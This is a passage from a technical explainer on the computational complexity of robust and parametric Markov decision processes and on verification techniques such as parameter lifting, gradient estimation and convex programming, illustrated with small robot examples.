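If a round trip through all the towns exists, nature can send the agent along it and reach the limit. The converse uses Birkhoff's theorem that any probabilities obeying both rules are a weighted average of deterministic plans, each with exactly one road into and one road out of every town. If one of these plans led home in fewer than n steps, the agent would sometimes return early and nature would miss the limit. So if nature reaches the limit, every plan in the average is a round trip through all n towns. Comparing the robust value with 1/(1 − γⁿ) therefore determines whether a round trip exists.

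The problem is hard only because the rule about incoming roads adds n linear equations that link the states. Without them, nature could choose separately for each town, and the problem could be solved in polynomial time.

The 2013 proof instead uses 0/1 integer programming, which means deciding whether some choice of zeros and ones satisfies a list of linear inequalities. As Kumar, Gupta and colleagues recount it, each variable becomes an unknown probability and the inequalities go directly into the uncertainty set. A large reward penalises nature for choosing values between 0 and 1. The problem is NP-hard in the strong sense, meaning it stays hard even if all the numbers in the input are small.

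Even approximating the robust value is hard. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* notes that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute it to within ε in time polynomial in the input size and log(1/ε), which is proportional to the number of digits of accuracy. For the round (s,a)-rectangular sets, only the exact comparison with a threshold was difficult. If the transitions are linked by polynomials in shared parameters, the exact problem is as hard as the existential theory of the reals.

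A verifier may still get a useful bound. The same paper describes an approximate method from 2013 that restricts each state's value to a linear function of the unknowns. The robot on the very wet floor shows what this gains. Let y(p) and x(p) be upper bounds on the probability of falling from the middle and the start. They are valid if, for every p from 0.4 to 0.6,

y(p) ≥ p and x(p) ≥ (1 − p) y(p).

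If both bounds must be constants, the best choice is y = 0.6 and x = 0.36, which gives the interval result again. If they may be linear in p, the bounds y(p) = p and x(p) = 0.25 certify the limit of 0.3, because p(1 − p) never exceeds 0.25. In larger models the true values are rarely close to linear in the unknowns, so some of the gap usually remains.

### Links that an algorithm can handle

In a factor model, every transition distribution is a known mixture of a few unknown distributions, called factors. In a medical model, one factor might describe what happens next to patients who respond to treatment, and another what happens to the rest. Each combination of health state and treatment then mixes the two factors in its own known proportions. In *Robust Markov Decision Process*, Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018) showed that if nature chooses each factor separately, some deterministic policy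 is optimal and an algorithm can find it efficiently.

Nature chooses each factor to lead to next states with low values. Which next states have low values does not depend on where the patient is now, so one choice of each factor is the worst for all states at once, and value iteration works as usual. For the same reason, linking the states through shared factors does not improve the robust value. If every state had its own copy of the factors, nature would make the same choice in each copy, and the robust value would be identical. This argument fails if the reward depends on the next state in a way that differs from state to state, since a factor that is worst for one state may then be harmless for another. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues report that Grand-Clément, Si and Wang showed in 2024 that models of this kind are either equivalent to s-rectangular ones or intractable.

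Linking transitions through a single error budget for the whole model does reduce pessimism. Suppose the absolute deviations from the estimated probabilities, summed over all states and actions, are at most β. A large error in one place then leaves less room for errors elsewhere. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues split the worst-case choice into two steps, first dividing the budget among the states and actions and then choosing the probabilities within that division. For any fixed division, the remaining uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular. The worst change then moves probability from the same good next states to the same bad ones everywhere, and only the amount differs.

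The hardness proofs do not apply to such a set because they need many linear constraints, and a budget provides only one. An integer program whose only constraint is "choose at most g items" is easy to solve by choosing the items that improve the objective most, up to g of them. The conference version of the work, *Non-rectangular Robust MDPs with Normed Uncertainty Sets* (2025), announces the first polynomial-time algorithm for evaluating a policy under an L₁ budget of this kind.

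This is possible because the worst case changes only one distribution in the whole model. For a fixed direction, the policy's value is a ratio of two linear functions of how the budget is divided, so it is lowest at a corner, where the entire budget goes to one state and action. By the same reasoning, the worst direction moves probability from a single next state to a single other one. With β = 0.1, the amount moved is 0.05. For n states and m actions there are fewer than n³m such changes, and a verifier could evaluate the policy under each of them by solving linear equations.

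The method has two practical limitations. First, its analysis assumes a budget so small that no allowed change makes a probability negative. Taken literally, this requires every state to have a positive estimated probability of moving to every state, which rules out most models of robots or networks. Second, L₂ budgets involve a harder subproblem at each step, which the algorithm in the 2025 preprint solves only approximately. In the preprint's tests, a general-purpose optimiser found slightly worse cases on average, so the approximation can miss the worst case. The computed robust value may then be too high, which makes it unsuitable as a guarantee.

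### A finite list of models

Sometimes the uncertainty set is a list of models, one from each of several studies or experts. Checking a fixed policy is then easy, because the verifier solves the linear equations once for each model and takes the worst result.

Finding a good policy is hard because the policy must make the same choice in a given state whichever model is correct. Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, sketch a proof that solving non-rectangular robust MDPs is NP-hard. Their proof uses states to represent the clauses of a logical formula. A similar idea works when the possible models are given as a list. For the formula "(a or b) and (not a or c)", each variable becomes a state with the actions "true" and "false", and each clause becomes a model. Both models start at a. In the first model, "true" at a leads to the goal and "false" leads to b, where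 "true" leads to the goal and "false" to failure. In the second model, "false" at a leads to the goal and "true" leads to c, where "true" leads to the goal and "false" to failure. A memoryless policy reaches the goal with certainty in both models exactly when the choices it makes with certainty satisfy the formula. Deciding whether such a policy exists is therefore as hard as satisfiability.

Steimle, Ahluwalia and colleagues (2021) look for policies that do well on average across the listed models or in the worst of them (*Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models*). Earlier methods relied on mixed-integer programs (linear programs where some variables must be whole numbers) and could handle only small instances.

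A policy with memory can do much better, because its first moves may reveal which model is correct. Suppose the delivery robot faces the two corridors on every second step, receives a reward of 1 each time it gets through, and has γ = 0.9. The trolley never moves, so p is either 0 or 1. The best memoryless policy tosses a coin every time and has a robust value of 2.37. A policy that tosses a coin once and then sticks to the corridor the robot knows is free has a robust value of 4.29. This is Grand-Clément's example of a robust MDP in which every optimal policy needs memory. If p may also take any value between 0 and 1, the advantage disappears, because nature can choose p = 0.5. The first attempt then reveals nothing useful, and the best guarantee falls back to 2.37.

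Checking a list of values also cannot replace checking the whole range. If the robot on the very wet floor had to keep its failure probability below 0.245, it would pass at p = 0.4 and p = 0.6, where the probability is 0.24, but fail at p = 0.5.

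## Why are parametric Markov chains as hard as polynomial equations?

The robot that drives on has a single unknown, its slip probability p, and the maximum of p(1 − p) is easy to find. With many parameters, the failure probability of a chain can be almost any polynomial, up to shifting and scaling. Deciding whether some valuation keeps it within a limit is then as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a real solution. Junges and colleagues proved this with a construction by Ventsislav Chonev, who had used it in 2019 for interval chains in which several transitions can be required to have the same probability.

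The result holds even for simple models in which each transition probability is either a constant or has the form x or 1 − x, where the parameter x is like the unknown bias of a coin. Junges and colleagues use only these models because arbitrary polynomials raise a separate difficulty. If a state's only outgoing transition has a polynomial g as its probability, a valuation is meaningful only if g = 1, so finding any meaningful valuation already requires solving a polynomial equation.

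### From a chain to equations

Take the robot that backs up, and let x and y again be its probabilities of falling from the start and middle cells. To ask whether some slip probability in the region keeps the risk within 0.25, one writes:

there are real numbers p, x and y such that  
0.1 ≤ p ≤ 0.3  
x = (1 − p)y  
y = 0.05 + 0.95x  
x ≤ 0.25

With p unknown, the system is quadratic. One solution is p = 0.3 with x ≈ 0.104. A larger chain needs one variable for each state and one for each parameter, so the system grows only in proportion to the model. Feasibility for parametric chains is therefore in ETR.

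The same encoding works for MDPs. If at least one policy must meet the limit, each state's value must equal the value from one of its actions, which adds an "or" to the formula. If every policy must meet an upper limit, each state gets one inequality per action, because its value must be at least the value from every action.

### Transitions that vanish

The equations can have false solutions if a parameter may be 0 or 1, because some transitions then disappear. Consider a chain that fails immediately with probability x and otherwise enters a waiting state. From there it moves to the target with probability x at each step and stays put with probability 1 − x. Let s and w be the probabilities of reaching the target from the start and from the waiting state:

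s = (1 − x)w  
w = x + (1 − x)w

If x is positive, the chain eventually leaves the waiting state, so w = 1 and s = 1 − x. If x = 0, it waits forever and s = 0, so no valuation makes success certain. But x = 0, w = 1 and s = 1 solve both equations, because the second becomes w = w when x = 0.

For graph-preserving valuations, which keep every transition possible, a graph search can find the states that never reach the target before the equations are written. If valuations may remove transitions, the formula must encode this search. Junges and colleagues give every state two more variables, a truth value and a rank. Outside the target, a state is "true" exactly when some transition with positive probability leads to a "true" state of lower rank. If a state is "false", the formula sets its probability of reaching the target to 0. Because ranks must fall along the way to the target, a state cannot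 be "true" merely because it leads back to itself. In the example with x = 0, the waiting state would need a rank lower than its own to be "true", so it is "false", which gives w = 0 and s = 0.

### From a polynomial to a chain

The hardness proof goes in the opposite direction. It starts from the problem of deciding whether a polynomial f of degree 4 that is never negative satisfies f ≤ 0 for some values of its variables between 0 and 1. This problem is ETR-hard because the equations g₁ = 0, g₂ = 0, … all hold exactly where g₁² + g₂² + … = 0.

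The task is to build a chain whose reachability probability determines the value of f. In a chain without loops, this probability is the sum, over paths, of the product of the transition probabilities along each path. It can therefore contain factors such as 1 − x, but unlike a polynomial, it cannot subtract one product from another.

Junges and colleagues show the way round this on the polynomial

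f = −2x²y + y.

It takes negative values too, but the steps are the same. Imagine flipping coin y once and then coin x twice. All three flips land heads with probability x²y. Otherwise there is a first tail, which comes on the first flip with probability 1 − y, on the second with probability (1 − x)y and on the third with probability (1 − x)xy. These four probabilities add up to one, so

−x²y = (1 − x)xy + (1 − x)y + (1 − y) − 1.

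Substituting this into f gives

f = 2(1 − x)xy + 2(1 − x)y + 2(1 − y) + y − 2.

The only negative term left is the constant. Adding 2 removes it. The remaining coefficients add up to 7, so dividing by 8 turns them into probabilities, with 1/8 to spare:

(f + 2)/8 = ¼(1 − x)xy + ¼(1 − x)y + ¼(1 − y) + ⅛y.

One can read the chain off this line. From the start it enters one of four branches or goes straight to a sink, a state it never leaves:

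| Probability of entering | Transitions the chain must then pass to reach the target |
|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1 − x, then x, then y |
| 1/4 | 1 − x, then y |
| 1/4 | 1 − y |
| 1/8 | y |
| 1/8 | None, because this move leads to the sink |

At every transition in a branch, the remaining probability also leads to the sink. The chain has ten states and no loops except at the two end states. If x = 0.5 and y = 0.8, then f is 0.4, and the four branches contribute 0.05, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.1, which add up to 0.3 = (0.4 + 2)/8.

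The polynomial f can be at most 0 exactly when the chain can reach its target with probability at most 1/4. This happens, for instance, whenever x is at least 1/√2. Applying the same construction to −f handles thresholds of the form "at least". The value 1/4 is not essential either. Adding a new initial state that moves to the old one with probability 1/2, to the target with probability 3/8 and to the sink with probability 1/8 changes the threshold to 1/2.

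The construction takes polynomial time for any polynomial, since it rewrites a negative product of d factors as only d positive products and a constant. Together with the equations that show membership in ETR, it proves that feasibility with an "at most" or "at least" threshold is ETR-complete, even for chains without loops. The problem is no easier when every transition must have positive probability, because the question about f is just as hard when its variables must lie strictly between 0 and 1.

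The only feasible valuation may be irrational. Applying the construction to (2x² − 1)² gives a chain with one coin and three equally likely branches. It reaches the target with probability

(x⁴ + (1 − x)x + (1 − x))/3,

which is never less than 1/4 and equals 1/4 only at x = 1/√2. No fraction or finite decimal is a feasible valuation for the threshold "at most 1/4".

### Strict thresholds

The proof above does not cover the case where the probability must be strictly below or strictly above the threshold, since a polynomial that is never negative is never below 0. If a strict threshold can be met at all, it can be met with rational parameter values, because a small enough change to the parameters keeps the probability on the same side of the threshold. Junges and colleagues proved only that this version is NP-hard and left its exact complexity open.

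Their NP-hardness proof, which also builds on Chonev's work, encodes a logical formula with m clauses of three literals each, where a literal is a variable or its negation. For each variable, the chain twice flips a coin with unknown bias a, and fails unless both flips agree. It passes with probability a² + (1 − a)², which is 1 only if a is 0 or 1. After the last variable, it moves to the target with probability 1/(m + 1) and otherwise picks one of the clauses at random. Further parameters select a literal in that clause. The chain flips the literal's coin again, fails if the literal comes out false, and otherwise runs through the remaining variables and starts another round.

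If some truth values satisfy the formula, matching biases of 0 and 1 make success certain. If none do, then for every choice of biases there is a clause whose three literals each come out false with probability at least 1/2. Let s be the probability of success after the last variable. Then

s ≤ 1/(m + 1) + (m − ½)/(m + 1) · s,

which gives s ≤ 2/3. So the formula is satisfiable exactly when some valuation achieves a probability above 2/3. The wide gap between 2/3 and 1 has a further consequence. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can even estimate the highest reachability probability to within 0.1.

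The strict case follows from a lemma in a later paper on a different problem. *Minimising the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Kiefer and Tang, 2024) studies how similar an agent can make the behaviour of two states of an MDP. The lemma concerns polynomials that are sums of positive multiples of products, where each product has six factors of the form x or 1 − x. It is ETR-complete to decide whether such a polynomial exceeds a given number for some values of its variables between 0 and 1. Dividing the polynomial by the sum of its coefficients gives the reachability probability of a parametric chain with one branch for each product. Kiefer and Tang do not state the result for parametric chains, but it follows directly that strict thresholds are ETR-complete too, again even without loops. Swapping the target and the sink gives the same result for "below" instead of "above".

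The proof has to test an equation q = 0 with one strict inequality, where q is never negative. If q has no root in the unit ball, its smallest value there is at least 2 to the power −2ᵏ, for some k that is easy to compute. Testing whether q is below that number would therefore be enough, but writing the number out takes exponentially many digits. Kiefer and Tang make the inequality produce it by repeated squaring:

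(y₁ − 4)² + (y₂ − y₁²)² + … + (yₖ − yₖ₋₁²)² + yₖ²q(x) + ‖x‖² < 1

The squared differences keep y₁, y₂, y₃, … close to 4, 16, 256, …. Ten variables are enough to reach a 309-digit number. Since yₖ is so large, the inequality can hold only if q(x) is below the smallest positive minimum, which means q has a root. The remaining steps rescale the variables to between 0 and 1 and remove the minus signs with the same coin-flip identity as before.

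The main ingredient is older than the 2020 paper. Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow list a 2017 proof by Ouaknine and Worrell that deciding whether one strict polynomial inequality of degree 8 has a solution in a bounded domain is ETR-complete. *Beyond the Existential Theory of the Reals* (2022) has a version for degree 6 without the bound on the domain.

### Which restrictions help

The table shows the complexity of finding a suitable valuation. The threshold λ lies strictly between 0 and 1, and the results are the same for "at most", "at least", "below" and "above". The first two rows apply to both chains and MDPs.

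| Requirement on the reachability probability | Fixed number of parameters | Any number, no transition may vanish | Any number, transitions may vanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is above 0 | P | P | P |
| It is 0, it is 1, or it is below 1 | P | P | NP-complete |
| In a chain, it meets the threshold λ | P | ETR-complete | ETR-complete |
| In an MDP, it meets λ for some policy | In NP | ETR-complete | ETR-complete |
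| In an MDP, it meets λ for every policy | In NP | ETR-complete | ETR-complete |

Questions about probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 are easier because they depend only on which transitions exist. If no transition may vanish, a verifier can set every parameter to 1/2 and search the graph. If transitions may vanish, it matters only whether each parameter is 0, 1 or in between. With n parameters there are up to 3ⁿ combinations, but each is easy to check, so the problem is in NP. It is also NP-hard, because the chain for logical formulas is certain to succeed only if the biases encode a satisfying assignment. Checking whether a probability can be above 0 remains easy, because removing transitions never makes a target reachable.

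If every parameter must be 0 or 1, as when a designer decides which components to install, all the questions in the table are NP-complete. They are in NP because the list of zeros and ones is a short proof of a yes answer.

The last row describes a game in which the designer sets the parameters first and an opponent then chooses the policy. Junges and colleagues illustrate it with a variant of rock-paper-scissors, where the parameters are the player's probabilities for the three moves and the worst policy is the opponent's best response. In 2020 they were able to prove ETR-completeness for strict thresholds in this case because an opponent can test many inequalities at once. The initial state has one action for each polynomial, which leads to the chain for that polynomial. Every policy stays below the threshold exactly when all the polynomials are negative at the same point.

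### A few parameters

Many models have thousands of states but only two or three unknowns. In a chain, one can then eliminate the state variables before looking for parameter values. For the robot that backs up, solving the two equations for x gives

x = 0.05(1 − p)/(0.05 + 0.95p).

The condition x ≤ 0.25 is now an inequality in p alone, and it holds when p is at least 3/23, or about 0.130. The robot therefore exceeds the limit in the part of the region where p is between 0.1 and 0.130.

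In general the result is a fraction of two polynomials in the parameters. Winkler, Junges and colleagues (2019), in *On the Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, the conference version of the 2020 paper, note that the fraction's number of terms is polynomial in the number of states but exponential in the number of parameters. When the number of parameters is fixed, known algorithms solve the remaining polynomial inequality in polynomial time, with an exponent that grows with the number of parameters. If transition probabilities may be zero, a verifier repeats the calculation for each of the 3ⁿ combinations, which is a constant number when n is fixed.

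Elimination is less effective in an MDP, because each policy has its own fraction. For the robot, "drive on" is safer when p is below about 0.205, and "back up" is safer above that. With more states, there can be exponentially many policies to compare. If one good policy is enough, that policy serves as a short proof, and the verifier checks the resulting chain in polynomial time. If every policy must meet the threshold, the proof is a policy that is worst at a suitable valuation. The verifier then looks for a valuation at which this policy meets the threshold and no other action in any state would be worse. The parameters are the only variables in these conditions, so the check still takes polynomial time.

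Nobody has shown that the search for the policy is necessary. Junges and colleagues regard proving a lower bound for single-parameter MDPs as the most interesting problem they left open.

### From feasibility to certification

A safety certificate has to cover all valuations in the region, so certification is the complement of feasibility. The strictness changes sides:

| Certificate | A counterexample is a valuation with | Complexity for a fixed policy |
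|---|---|---|
| Failure probability below λ everywhere | Failure probability at least λ | coETR-complete |
| Failure probability at most λ everywhere | Failure probability above λ | coETR-complete |

coETR is the class of problems whose complement is in ETR. The results of Junges and colleagues give the first row, but for "at most", the usual form of a safety limit, they imply only coNP-hardness. The lemma of Kiefer and Tang removes the difference. By Meiburg's theorem, both problems also lie in the counting hierarchy.

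Suppose that ending in the sink counts as failure in the chain with three branches and one coin. The failure probability is at most 3/4 for every bias of the coin, so a certificate for that bound is correct. A certificate that the probability is always *below* 3/4 is wrong, because the probability equals 3/4 when the bias is 1/√2. This is the only counterexample, and testing a million decimal values would not find it because 1/√2 is irrational.

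A false "at most" certificate always has rational counterexamples, but they may be too long to write down. In the chains built from Kiefer and Tang's polynomials, the large number yₖ forces two of the rescaled parameters to be extremely close without being equal. With ten squaring variables, they must differ by less than 10⁻¹⁵⁰. The number of digits doubles with each further variable, so such counterexamples do not show that the problem is in coNP.

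With a fixed number of parameters, checking whether any parameter values make a fixed policy unsafe takes polynomial time. Certifying that none do also takes polynomial time, because P is closed under complement. Certifying that all policies of an MDP are safe is then in coNP, since an unsafe policy and its rational function are enough to verify a violation in polynomial time.

A designer may instead need to find one policy that works for every valuation. If the policy cannot randomise and the number of parameters is fixed, the problem is in NP, because the policy is a short proof. If the policy can randomise, its action probabilities are also real-valued unknowns. The problem then belongs to a class in which existentially quantified real variables come before universally quantified ones. Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow describe a hierarchy of such classes, with ETR and coETR at the lowest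 level.

Deciding whether one state is never worse than another, whatever the parameter values, is also coETR-complete, even if every state has only one action (Engelen, Pérez and Rao, 2023, *Graph-Based Reductions for Parametric and Weighted MDPs*). A model checker can use such comparisons to discard inferior actions in advance. The problem is only coNP-complete if each transition has its own parameter. The coETR-hardness proof puts arbitrary polynomials on the transitions and relies on the difficulty of finding any meaningful valuation, so it does not carry over to models built from coins.

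### Controllers that cannot see the whole state

Parameters can also stand for an agent's own decisions. Suppose a robot must walk past one door and go through the next, and both doors look the same. If it has no memory, it must enter each door with the same probability x. It succeeds with probability (1 − x)x, which is at most 1/4. This is the same polynomial as for the robot on the wet floor, except that x is now the probability that the robot decides to enter rather than the probability that it slips.

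The robot faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent receives an observation instead of the state. A memoryless policy must choose each action with the same probability in all states that share an observation, just as a parameter must take the same value on every transition where it occurs. A parametric Markov chain can also be translated into a POMDP. Each parameter x becomes an observation shared by all the states that use x. These states have two actions, and the agent chooses the first with probability x.

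Memory gives the policy more parameters. A robot with one bit of memory can record whether it has already passed a door, so it can enter with one probability before that and another afterwards. Setting these to 0 and 1 makes success certain. At every step, a controller with memory chooses an action and a next memory state based on its current memory state and the observation. With 2 memory states, 10 observations and 4 actions, there are 20 situations with 8 possible choices each, giving 140 free parameters. An algorithm that runs in polynomial time only for a fixed number of parameters is therefore little help here.

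Jansen and colleagues state that a POMDP has a policy with a given amount of memory that meets a reachability threshold exactly when the corresponding parametric chain is feasible. Finding such a policy is therefore ETR-complete. Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow list a closely related 2020 result by Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan about one-player games in which the player forgets earlier moves. Deciding whether the player can achieve an expected payoff of at least zero is ETR-complete, and deciding whether the expected payoff can be strictly positive is equally hard.

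The limit on memory is essential because no algorithm can decide, for every POMDP whose agent observes nothing and can only commit to a sequence of actions, whether some sequence succeeds with probability above 1/2. Kiefer and Tang rely on this classical result about probabilistic automata, which amount to POMDPs of this kind.

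## How are parametric models checked in practice?

The hardness proofs for parametric chains use models designed to be difficult. Models of protocols, circuits and robots are often easier, and several kinds of tool can handle them. The methods differ in what a successful run proves:

| Method | A successful run gives | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Random search, gradient descent, convex programming | One good valuation, which is easy to check | Nothing follows |
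| Solution function with a solver for real arithmetic | A proof for the whole region, or a counterexample | The tool runs out of time or memory |
| Parameter lifting | A proof for the whole region, or a counterexample | Parts of the region remain undecided |
| Fitting a polynomial to random samples | A statistical bound that may fail in a small part of the region | The error margin is too wide |

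### Searching for one good valuation

A verifier can check a candidate valuation by inserting it into the model and solving the linear equations of the resulting Markov chain exactly. This proves whether the limit holds for that valuation, so the search for a satisfying valuation or a counterexample can use guesses and approximations.

The simplest search tries random valuations. For the robot that backs up, with a limit of 0.25 and p between 0.1 and 0.3, about 85% of the region is feasible, so a few tries are enough. But if a model has 100 parameters and each must lie in the better half of its range, random search will almost never find a feasible valuation.

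Gradient descent computes how the failure probability changes with each parameter and takes a small step in the direction that lowers it, but it can get stuck at a local minimum. Suppose the robot that drives on falls with probability p(1 − p), where p is the slip probability, and a designer can choose any p from 0.1 to 0.6. Starting from p = 0.55, the descent moves up to 0.6 and stops there, with a failure probability of 0.24. The best choice is p = 0.1, which gives a failure probability of 0.09.

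For a chain with transition matrix A between its non-final states, the reachability probabilities satisfy x = Ax + b, where b contains the probabilities of moving directly to the target. Differentiating with respect to one parameter gives

∂x = (I − A)⁻¹((∂A)x + ∂b).

Computing an exact gradient requires solving a large linear system for each parameter. *Log-Derivative Trick for Parametric Markov Chains* (Gall, Hasuo and Seiller, 2026) instead estimates the gradient from simulated runs. The probability of a run is a product of transition probabilities, so its derivative is that product times the sum of the derivatives of the transition probabilities' logarithms. The method computes this sum along each run, multiplies it by the run's reward and averages the results over all runs.

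For example, if the robot drives on with p = 0.4 and a fall counts as a reward of 1, only runs in which it grips and then slips contribute, each adding −1/0.6 + 1/0.4 ≈ 0.833. These runs have probability 0.24, so the average over all runs tends to 0.2, the true derivative 1 − 2p. The estimate is unbiased (correct on average) if runs end with probability 1 and are not too long on average. However, if the failure probability is 10⁻⁸, a thousand simulated runs will almost certainly contain no failure, and the estimated gradient will then be zero.

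Gall and colleagues tested the method on 100 synthetic chains with 5,000 states and 100 parameters, giving each optimiser 100 seconds on one processor core. Gradient estimates from 10 or 100 runs per step gave the fastest early progress, while the exact solvers completed very few steps. With 100,000 runs, the error in the estimated gradient was about 5% of the gradient's length. On chains with about 260,000 states, one of the exact solvers needed more than 200 seconds to compute a single gradient. Sampling time depends on the length of the runs rather than the number of states, so it would be much longer for a model that loops many times before it ends. The measured times exclude the final exact evaluation needed to prove that the valuation meets the limit.

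Convex programming works directly on the equations, which are hard to solve because they multiply unknowns, as in x = (1 − p)y. Sequential convex programming replaces each product with its linear approximation near the current guess, solves the resulting linear program within a small distance of that guess, and repeats. For the robot that backs up, the search starts at p = 0.1, where the failure probability is 0.310, and p may change by at most 0.05. The linear program's solution is p = 0.15, with a predicted failure probability of 0.191. A model checker computes the true value as 0.221, which is below 0.25, so the search stops.

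A related method, the convex-concave procedure, writes each product as a difference of two squares and replaces only the subtracted square with a linear function. For an upper limit, this makes the constraints stricter, so every solution also satisfies the original constraints. Cubuktepe and colleagues developed both methods for parametric MDPs. Heck, Quatmann and colleagues note in *Generalized Parameter Lifting* (2025) that convex programming and gradient descent scale to thousands of parameters. Neither method can show that a region contains no feasible valuation.

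### Computing the exact solution function

The solution function gives the reachability probability as a formula in the parameters. State elimination, which Daws introduced, computes this formula by removing one state at a time and redirecting the transitions that passed through it.

For the robot that backs up, removing the middle cell leaves a direct transition from the start to "fallen" with probability 0.05(1 − p) and a loop at the start with probability 0.95(1 − p). Dividing by the probability of leaving the loop gives the same formula as solving the two equations did:

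0.05(1 − p) / (1 − 0.95(1 − p)) = 0.05(1 − p) / (0.05 + 0.95p).

For the simulated die with two biased coins, Junges, Ábrahám and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models*, give the probability of the outcome "two" as

p(1 − p)(1 − q) / (1 − pq),

where p and q are the coins' probabilities of heads.

The functions can become very large. With 100 non-final states and transition probabilities that are linear in the parameters, the numerator and denominator can each have degree 100. A polynomial of that degree has at most 101 terms with one parameter, 5,151 with two, about 97 million with five, and about 47 trillion with ten.

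The order in which a tool eliminates states affects the size of the intermediate results. To keep these results small, the tool must also repeatedly find and cancel common factors of polynomials. Fraction-free Gaussian elimination, which Baier and colleagues applied to parametric chains, avoids most of this work. It combines equations by cross-multiplication and then divides by a polynomial that is guaranteed to be a factor. This prevents unnecessary growth in the intermediate results but does not make the final function smaller.

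Once the function is known, a solver for real arithmetic such as Z3, MathSAT or SMT-RAT can search the region for a counterexample. For the robot that drives on across the very wet floor, with a limit of 0.3, it looks for a p that satisfies

0.4 ≤ p ≤ 0.6 and p(1 − p) > 0.3.

No such p exists, which proves the robot meets the limit. The solver can also be given the original equations, without elimination, but they have an extra unknown for every state. Heck and colleagues, citing experiments by Junges and colleagues, call parameter lifting the only viable way to verify a region for anything but toy examples.

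### Parameter lifting

Quatmann and colleagues introduced parameter lifting in 2016. It uses the fast algorithms for interval models and corrects their pessimism by splitting the region:

1. Give each state its own copy of the parameters. For the robot on the very wet floor, the start cell gets p₁ and the middle cell p₂, each between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. Find the highest and lowest failure probabilities of the resulting interval model. Here the highest is (1 − 0.4) × 0.6 = 0.36 and the lowest is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.
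3. If the highest value meets the limit, every valuation in the region is safe. If the lowest exceeds it, every valuation is unsafe.
4. Otherwise, check a few individual valuations. If one of them exceeds the limit, it is a counterexample and the check is over.
5. If there is still no answer, split the region and start again with each part.

With a limit of 0.3, the first round is inconclusive. After splitting the range at 0.5, the copies can differ by at most 0.1 instead of 0.2. The highest value is then (1 − 0.4) × 0.5 = 0.30 for the lower half and (1 − 0.5) × 0.6 = 0.30 for the upper half. Both meet the limit, so the robot is safe for every p from 0.4 to 0.6.

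A tighter limit needs more pieces:

| Limit | Equal pieces needed |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2 |
| 0.26 | 10 |
| 0.251 | 100 |
| 0.25 | No number is enough |

In the last row, the limit equals the true maximum, and the bound for a piece that contains p = 0.5 is always slightly too high, so splitting never terminates. Heck and colleagues note that it terminates in every other case. A tool can reduce the work by splitting only the undecided pieces, which here are the ones nearest to 0.5.

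The same procedure can map a region that contains both safe and unsafe valuations. In the die example, Junges and colleagues cover 95% of the parameter space with rectangles that are entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The uncovered part lies along the curve that separates safe valuations from unsafe ones.

The original version of parameter lifting turns the interval model into an ordinary MDP. If a probability is p or 1 − p, the worst value for a state's copy of p is at one end of its range, so each state gets one action for each end. If the model is already an MDP and the policy should keep failures rare, the policy is chosen to minimize the failure probability and the copies' values to maximize it, which makes the result a stochastic game. Solving the game gives a policy that works for every valuation in one piece, but different pieces may need different policies. For example, on the ordinary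 wet floor with a limit of 0.2, splitting at p = 0.2 certifies "drive on" for the lower half, with a bound of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and "back up" for the upper half, with a bound of 0.167.

Separate copies can also create loops that no valuation allows. Suppose a robot moves back and forth between two rooms, and finds the exit with probability p on each visit to the first room and 1 − p on each visit to the second. It eventually gets out whatever p is. But if p can be anything from 0 to 1, separate copies allow both exit probabilities to be 0, so the computed minimum probability of getting out is 0 instead of 1. Splitting the range at 0.5 solves this, because one of the exits then has a probability of at least 0.5 in each half. The original version of parameter lifting cannot handle regions that include 0 or 1, since some transitions vanish at those values. The generalised version by Heck and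 colleagues can, because it detects these loops in the interval chain and merges each into a single state.

### Why splitting becomes expensive, and how to avoid it

If each parameter's range has to be cut into ten pieces, a model with two parameters can require 100 boxes, and a model with ten parameters can require ten billion. Early versions of parameter lifting split every box along all parameters at once. Later versions choose a few parameters for each split, but this only helps if the other parameters have little effect on the bound.

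Splitting is unnecessary if all the copies of a parameter have their worst value at the same end of the range. For example, suppose a robot crosses three wet cells, slips in each with probability p, and falls if it slips in any of them. A higher p makes a fall more likely in every cell, so the worst case in the interval model uses the highest p in all three. Since all the copies have the same value, this worst case is also a valuation of the original parametric model, and the bound is exact.

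Even when the copies disagree, the overall probability may still be monotone in a parameter, meaning that it only rises or only falls as the parameter increases. The tool can then fix that parameter at the worse end of its range. For the die, suppose p lies between 0.1 and 0.9, q lies between 3/4 and 5/6, and the probability of "two" must be at most 3/20. The solution function falls as q increases, whatever p is, so only q = 3/4 needs checking. This leaves p(1 − p)/(4 − 3p), whose maximum is 1/9, at p = 2/3. This is below 3/20, so the limit holds in the whole region.

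If the robot drives on, its failure probability rises with p until p = 0.5 and then falls. A tool that can prove this gets the exact maximum, 0.25, by evaluating only p = 0.5. No amount of ordinary splitting would certify that value. Spel, Junges and Katoen built monotonicity checks into parameter lifting for this purpose. Proving monotonicity can be difficult, so a practical check looks for simple sufficient conditions, such as a fixed ranking of a state's successors from better to worse.

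Heck and colleagues instead change the model before lifting it. Their "big-step" transformation merges successive transitions that depend on the same parameter. For the robot that drives on, it replaces the two cells with one step that ends in a fall with probability p(1 − p). For p between 0.4 and 0.6, this probability is between 0.24 and 0.25, so the limit of 0.3 holds without splitting the range. The original parameter lifting could not use the merged model because p(1 − p) is not monotone, but the generalised version computes an interval for any polynomial.

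The transformation also moves constant probabilities after parametric ones. In an example from the paper, a commuter takes a bike with probability p and otherwise a bus, which is on time 40% of the time. The bike is on time only when the wind is favourable, which is half the time. If the wind comes first in the model, p appears in two states. The interval model allows p to differ between them, so its worst case is taking the bus when the wind is good and the bike when it is bad, which gives a probability of only 0.2 of arriving on time. If the choice of vehicle comes first, p appears once and the lower bound is 0.4, the true minimum.

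The order of different parameters stays the same, because swapping them makes the bounds tighter for some regions and looser for others.

### How well generalised parameter lifting performs

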